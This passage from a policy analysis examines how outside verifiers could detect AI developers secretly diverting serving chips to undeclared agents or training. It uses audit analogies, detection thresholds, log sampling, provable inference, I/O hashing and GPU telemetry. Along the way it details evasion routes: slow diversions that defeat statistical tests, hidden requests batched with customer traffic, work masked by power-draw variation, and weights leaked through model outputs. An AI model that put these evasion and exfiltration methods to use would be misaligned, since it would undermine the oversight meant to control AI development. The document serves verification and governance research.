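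The three estimates differ by only 4%. For OpenAI's serving compute, the estimate based on money is about 40 times the estimate based on ChatGPT messages converted to tokens. The pizza method works because anyone can buy and weigh a pizza, but outsiders can't measure the chip time behind a GPT-6 answer.

The choice of benchmark matters when estimating one quantity from another. In a 1988 case, the US Tax Court accepted an estimate of a restaurant's sales based on the flour it had bought. But it criticised the IRS for taking the amount of flour per pizza from retail chains without checking that the restaurant's pizzas were similar. An outsider who uses Kimi's speed to estimate how many chips OpenAI uses is open to the same criticism.

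The guide also describes an owner who left more than $50,000 of purchases out of the accounts so that the profit margin would look normal despite the missing sales. Auditors found the omission by asking the suppliers. A developer could similarly adjust its reported costs to fit its declaration, and comparing those costs with a cloud company's bills might reveal the change.

Auditors usually treat a discrepancy as a reason to ask questions. The current IRS manual tells examiners to resolve possible underreporting of 10% or more with the taxpayer's help. A departure from industry norms isn't enough by itself to justify replacing the taxpayer's figures with an estimate, unless the taxpayer refuses to cooperate. In the California Office of Tax Appeals' *Appeal of Partnership of Damadian, et al* (2022), the state's auditors had expected a business to charge at least 200% more than its goods cost.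 Its reported sales implied only 136%, which made them about 21% lower than expected, so the auditors observed the business for three full days.

The same approach would work for a gap in serving compute. A gap of 100,000 chips at OpenAI would be well within the error of the estimate, so it couldn't support an accusation, but it could still justify asking what the chips were being used for.

### Watching one company over time

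Under the IRS manual, a variation of 5% or more from a business's own past needs discussing with the taxpayer, while the threshold for departures from industry norms is 10%. Similarly, an outsider who overestimates OpenAI's chip speed by a factor of three will probably make the same mistake next quarter, so the ratio of declared to implied compute will be wrong but steady. A sudden change in that ratio could then count as evidence.

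How much this helps depends on how closely the errors in successive estimates match. If ρ is the correlation between them, then:

> error in the change = error in one estimate × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the correlation is 0.95, which is a guess, the error in the money-based estimate falls from 18% to about 6%, and the threshold for OpenAI falls from about 300,000 chips to a little over 90,000. That many chips could still support nearly three runs the size of Meta's largest in 2025.

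An honest developer's ratio also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a developer had 500,000 chips, an outsider still using the old price would overestimate that number by 150,000, and the developer could divert that many without opening a gap. Chips have also historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. An outsider who missed that would make the opposite mistake and find a gap at an honest company.

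Revenue can move even faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its compute expense as a share of revenue fell by a third between the first two quarters, then rose by a fifth when it rented expensive chips at short notice. The rise alone would have slightly exceeded the threshold for a change, which was about 19% in the calculation above.

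Gaps measured before and after a new contract may also not be comparable. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft sells its models. OpenAI lost that revenue but kept all its own serving chips, so an outsider who assumed the same margin as before would see the gap widen immediately.

Efficiency gains are more worrying, because a dishonest developer could secretly divert the chips they free. For a developer with 500,000 serving chips and steady traffic, a 20% saving like the one OpenAI reported in July 2026 would free 100,000. If the developer said nothing and used those chips to run undeclared agents, its declared compute, revenue and token count would all stay the same, and so would the ratio of compute to revenue or tokens. To detect the diversion, a verifier would have to expect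 that ratio to fall and correctly estimate by how much.

A patient developer can exploit this. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly plutonium accounts to see which losses the usual statistical tests would catch. One of the better methods uses Page's test, which keeps a running score:

> new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this month's shortfall ÷ σ − an allowance)

Small shortfalls in successive months can therefore together trigger an alarm. Bonner and colleagues combined two versions, one tuned for sudden losses and one for slow ones. The table shows how often the combination detected a loss, with false alarms held to 5% a year.

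| Errors that persist from month to month | Loss of 3σ in the sixth month | Loss of 0.3σ in every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 2% | 98% | 8% |

With the larger persistent error, the test caught the slow loss barely more often than it would have raised a false alarm, even though the total loss was bigger. A test designed with full knowledge of the pattern of losses would have caught it only 11% of the time. Balancing the accounts more often doesn't necessarily help. Bonner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that yearly balances can detect the best-planned slow diversion more often than monthly ones, although monthly balances are better at catching a sudden diversion.

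An outsider's errors about AI companies mostly persist from one estimate to the next, because every estimate uses the same guesses about margin, model size and chip speed. Tracking the ratio between declared and estimated compute is therefore mainly useful for catching sudden changes, such as a developer declaring 200,000 more serving chips in a quarter when its traffic and prices have hardly moved. It would not reveal that a developer had been diverting chips since its first declaration, because the diversion would already be part of the baseline.

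## What inspected records would add

Outsiders have to guess a developer's margin, model sizes and traffic. The developer has records of what its chips cost, which jobs they ran and how many tokens they processed, so a verifier who could inspect those records could replace most of the guesses with measurements.

### Which records would help most

The table ranks five kinds of record by how much each would improve an estimate of serving compute.

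| Record | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip-hours by job | The number of chips that ran jobs labelled as serving | Whether the labels are true |
| 2. Measured throughput of each model | Chip speed, the largest unknown in the calculation by volume | Who sent the requests |
| 3. Token totals by model, kind of token and class of customer | The mix of traffic, including free and internal use | Whether the accounts belong to real outsiders, and any work that bypasses the meter |
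| 4. Audited split of compute cost by purpose | The serving cost in the calculation by money | The chip-hour price, and whether the company's own categories are honest |
| 5. Utilisation and power logs | Spare capacity for busy hours | What the busy chips were doing |

Chip-hours by job come first because they make most of the estimating unnecessary. The software that assigns work to chips logs which chips each job held and for how long. Adding up the hours labelled as serving gives the serving compute directly. But a log entry for 1,000 chips running "customer inference" doesn't show that any customer sent the requests.

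Throughput records and token totals would narrow the token-based estimate much more together than separately. Because the estimate relies on guesses about model size, request length and peak demand, the top of its 90% interval is 6.4 times the bottom. Knowing each model's throughput for a given kind of request would cut that ratio to 3.7, and token totals showing the mix of requests would cut it to 4.5. With both, only the factor of 2 for peak demand would remain. Throughput therefore ranks slightly higher, although token totals would also separate paying, free and internal use. Audits of token meters can confirm individual bills but not these totals.

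The verifier would have to measure throughput itself on a sample of busy servers. Otherwise, a developer could divide its tokens by its declared number of chips and report the result as its throughput, and the calculation would return the declared number.

An audited split of compute cost would settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's Azure bill, where at least $2 billion of inference spending may have been for research. It ranks fourth because the auditor starts from the company's own categories and would need the job logs anyway to test them.

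### The threshold for OpenAI, recalculated

The money-based estimate of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025 was 502,000 H100-equivalents. Its error comes from the serving cost (about 9%), the chip-hour price (16%), and inference that OpenAI may have booked as research (a guessed 20%). The detection threshold is 3.29 times the combined error, or about 440,000 chips.

The next table recalculates the threshold, assuming that inspection cuts the errors to 2% each for serving cost, chip price and token count, 5% each for throughput and utilisation, and 1% for logged chip-hours. These figures are guesses, and a real inspection might leave larger errors.

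| Records the verifier inspects | Combined error | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 440,000 chips |
| Audited split of compute cost | 16% | 270,000 chips |
| Audited split and suppliers' invoices | 3% | 47,000 chips |
| Token totals, measured throughput and utilisation | 7% | 120,000 chips |
| Chip-hours by job | 1% | 17,000 chips |

The audited split is much less useful without the invoices, which establish the price of a chip-hour. A verifier who can get either should therefore ask for both.

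Even the lowest threshold is more than three times the 5,000 chips that would fit the rules Baker and colleagues have in mind. The thresholds of 47,000 and 17,000 also apply only to a developer whose records contradict its declaration. If it has labelled its hidden agents as serving in the job log, the accounts and the declaration, the three will match, leaving no gap to measure. The token records give a less precise estimate, but they are harder to reconcile with a false label. Hidden work adds chips without adding any customers' tokens, so the developer would have to invent the tokens too.

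Job logs become far more useful if the verifier tests individual entries instead of adding them up. Suppose it picks chip-hours at random from those labelled as serving and asks the developer to show what each chip was doing. If a share f of the labels is false and the verifier tests n chip-hours:

> chance of finding at least one false label = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If OpenAI had diverted 5,000 of 502,000 chips, 1% of the labels would be false, and 300 tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had diverted 32,000 chips, the number used in Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025, 46 tests would give the same chance. The number of tests needed depends on the share of false labels and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

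This assumes that the log covers every chip and that a test always exposes a false label. If tests exposed only half of the false labels, the verifier would need about 600 tests instead of 300. Most technical proposals for checking AI workloads are attempts to make such a test reliable without revealing the developer's secrets to the verifier.

### Testing whether the declared work took place

Inspectors can test a log entry by rerunning its requests. If the log lists the requests a chip handled in an hour, a second chip of the same type should produce the same answers in about the same time. Any large difference in time would mean the first chip had capacity left over for something else. At a rent of $2.00 per chip-hour, repeating 300 chip-hours costs $600.

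Repeating the work poses a confidentiality problem because it requires access to the model's weights and the customers' text. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes three solutions. The developer could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer could supply a mathematical proof that it did the work correctly. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype but doesn't report test results.

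Anthropic has built a prototype of the third kind, called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic expects such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast developers advance.

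*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor checks the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

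A developer could not afford to prove all its traffic at that cost. But proving everything run in 300 sampled chip-hours would take about 21,600 chip-hours, which cost $43,000 to rent. That is very little for a company that spends billions on inference, although proofs for a model much larger than Maverick would probably cost more.

A FlashProve proof would help with the second and third records in the ranking, because it confirms which model produced the tokens and therefore which throughput applies. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and would let an auditor check whether it is the version outside evaluators tested. A proof can't show that a real customer sent the request, or that the chip did nothing else that hour. Anthropic cautions that its paper, its formally checked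 protocol and its working code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Auditors who repeat the work have had to accept approximate matches, because chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that this tolerance leaves room for a developer to process unreported requests in the same batch as reported ones. An undeclared agent could be hidden this way, sharing a chip with paying customers. Cankaya finds that two widely used inference programs give the same output every time under fixed conditions. An auditor who knew those conditions could insist on an exact match, which a request missing from the log would probably prevent.

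Exact repetition may be hard to achieve across a large company. One reader of *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, a design on the web forum LessWrong, objects that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software prevents exact repetition, and that any update can do the same without warning. The reader accepts that exact repetition works for one model's inference but doubts that anyone could maintain it for every training run in a fleet. Checking a serving declaration is closer to the inference case, since chips that really serve customers run only inference. DeepSeek has also published software for repeatable inference with V4, which it says causes little loss of speed.

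### Testing whether anything else took place

A developer could write a false log after the event. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a system designed to prevent this. A device on the cables between a cluster and the outside world turns all traffic into short codes called hashes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Nobody can recover the traffic from a hash, but anyone who has the traffic can recompute the hash. When the verifier later picks a hash, the developer has to produce the exact traffic that matches it, so it can't invent customer requests afterwards.

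Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because optical splitters, which are pieces of glass with no software, give each side its own copy of the traffic. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on drives costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. According to the proposal, a small team should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, but the proposal reports no test of complete hardware.

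The device limits what can leave the cluster but doesn't restrict what runs inside it. A developer could also try to hide information in the model's answers. Each token can carry up to about 17 bits, and repeating the computation accounts for all but about 0.1 bits. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that remainder adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The limit is too loose to keep a large model inside, and repeating the computation exactly would tighten it most. Written research findings take up far less space than a model, so this kind of limit would be even less effective against agents whose output is ideas.

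For internal work, a verifier could measure the chips' activity directly. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent puzzles to a chip and timed the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. They tested four kinds of puzzle on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips. Three run continuously and noticeably slow the chip's normal work or use a lot of power. The fourth requires the chip, at random moments up to two minutes apart, to compute something from a 60-gigabyte block of data stored in its memory. If the block is no longer there, the answer takes over a third of a second longer.

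An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the block leaves little room for a large model. The memory test therefore suits chips that the developer has declared as spare capacity, where it could confirm that they were idle. It is much less useful on chips serving customers, because a hidden agent and a customer's request can use the same model in the same memory. Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often their tests raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they describe the results as indicators of activity, not proofs.

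Even a perfect power meter could miss some hidden computation, although every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much it would fail to rule out. They measured an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of two with the data being multiplied, even in a single number format. A developer could therefore claim that its declared work needed more energy than it did, and use the difference for undeclared computation.

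| What the verifier has | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format, worst case | 116% |
| The same, if hidden work must use the same number format | 66% |
| Power readings and all the extra checks considered | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. These figures are upper bounds that a developer might not reach in practice. A schedule the team built to match honest energy use hid at least 41%. The extra checks behind the last row include repeating the declared work under the conditions seen in the original run.

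A developer can hide the most work when declared work uses about 42% of the chip's capacity. With less declared work, there is less energy use to mask the hidden work, and with more, the chip has less free time. A serving fleet that is busy by day and quiet at night could easily average close to 42%. If the 5.9% applied to OpenAI's 502,000 chips, the developer could hide about 30,000 chips' worth of work, nearly enough for Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025. Power logs are therefore a weak substitute for job records, though they could expose a developer that claimed its chips were idle while they drew close to full power.

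None of these methods can establish who the work was for. Someone has to match the sampled requests to customers, invoices and payments, and even then the customer might be a friend of the developer. People inside the company are more likely to know. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their main layers of verification, partly because these need no new technology, but they consider the effectiveness of both unclear. It depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal those people are.

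### The dispute over totals

A verifier that can test individual chip-hours may not need totals. A developer could keep to a permitted ratio of training to inference and still use its inference compute to run forbidden agents. Total training compute has the same limitation, since it reveals almost nothing about what a model did after training. Those who think totals are not enough to guard against covert development want a tamper-proof record of individual jobs that a verifier can sample later.

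The calculations above support them on the main point. Without inspected records, a verifier would reliably notice a diversion from OpenAI's serving fleet only if it involved several hundred thousand chips, while a verifier with a few hundred well-tested samples could detect a diversion of 5,000 chips. A determined developer could also give an innocent explanation for almost any gap, and the explanation would often be believable because honest developers have similar gaps.

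The commercial check is still worth keeping because it can help the verifier decide where to sample. Suppose the 5,000 diverted chips are all in one group of 50,000 that supposedly serves a single product, and that product's revenue and traffic look too small for so many chips. Within that group 10% of the labels are false, so 30 random tests give the same 95% chance of finding at least one false label as 300 across the whole fleet. The verifier would still need some random tests elsewhere, or the developer could move the hidden work to a product whose figures looked large enough for its chips.

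The check also makes a false declaration harder to maintain. A developer that has falsely declared 5,000 chips as serving must keep its job log, token totals, supplier invoices and accounts consistent with that declaration every quarter, even though different people handle each of them. This probably matters most for the developers Cankaya has in mind, who follow the rules only when they think they are likely to be caught, because even a modest increase in the chance of discovery could affect whether they comply.

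An outsider can make the commercial comparison today with published figures, whereas nobody has built the full sampling system. The comparison is therefore worth using now, as long as nobody treats a small gap as proof of compliance.

### Who can see the records now

Financial auditors probably have the best access to the cost records. They can ask for ledgers, contracts and suppliers' invoices, and can refuse to approve accounts they believe are wrong. But they look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and for a loss-making company they often set that threshold at around 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Renting 5,000 chips for a year costs $88 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so an auditor might reasonably treat a false label on that scale as too small to pursue. Auditors also have a duty of confidentiality and would normally need the company's consent or a legal order before giving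 its records to a verifier.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers, but they are for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The documents must cover the computing used to train a model, but the Act doesn't require a regular account of inference capacity. The Commission can demand further information it needs to judge compliance, so it could probably obtain serving records in a particular case. But the Act doesn't let it decide how a developer divides its chips between research and customers.

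Outside evaluators may see more of the daily work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing it. OpenAI has also had embedded evaluators since late 2026.

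METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of what evaluators learn can reach the public. It covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what a verifier of agent development would care about. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was also allowed to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information. A government relying on such a report would have to trust METR's judgement because it couldn't redo the calculation.

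Access also doesn't give evaluators authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, and argues that METR is also too small and too socially close to the company. Gyges wrote a month before the access began, and METR's openness about the redactions counts somewhat in its favour. But a bank's supervisors can report to an agency with the legal power to make the bank change course. No auditor, regulator or evaluator appears to have such power over how an AI developer allocates its compute.
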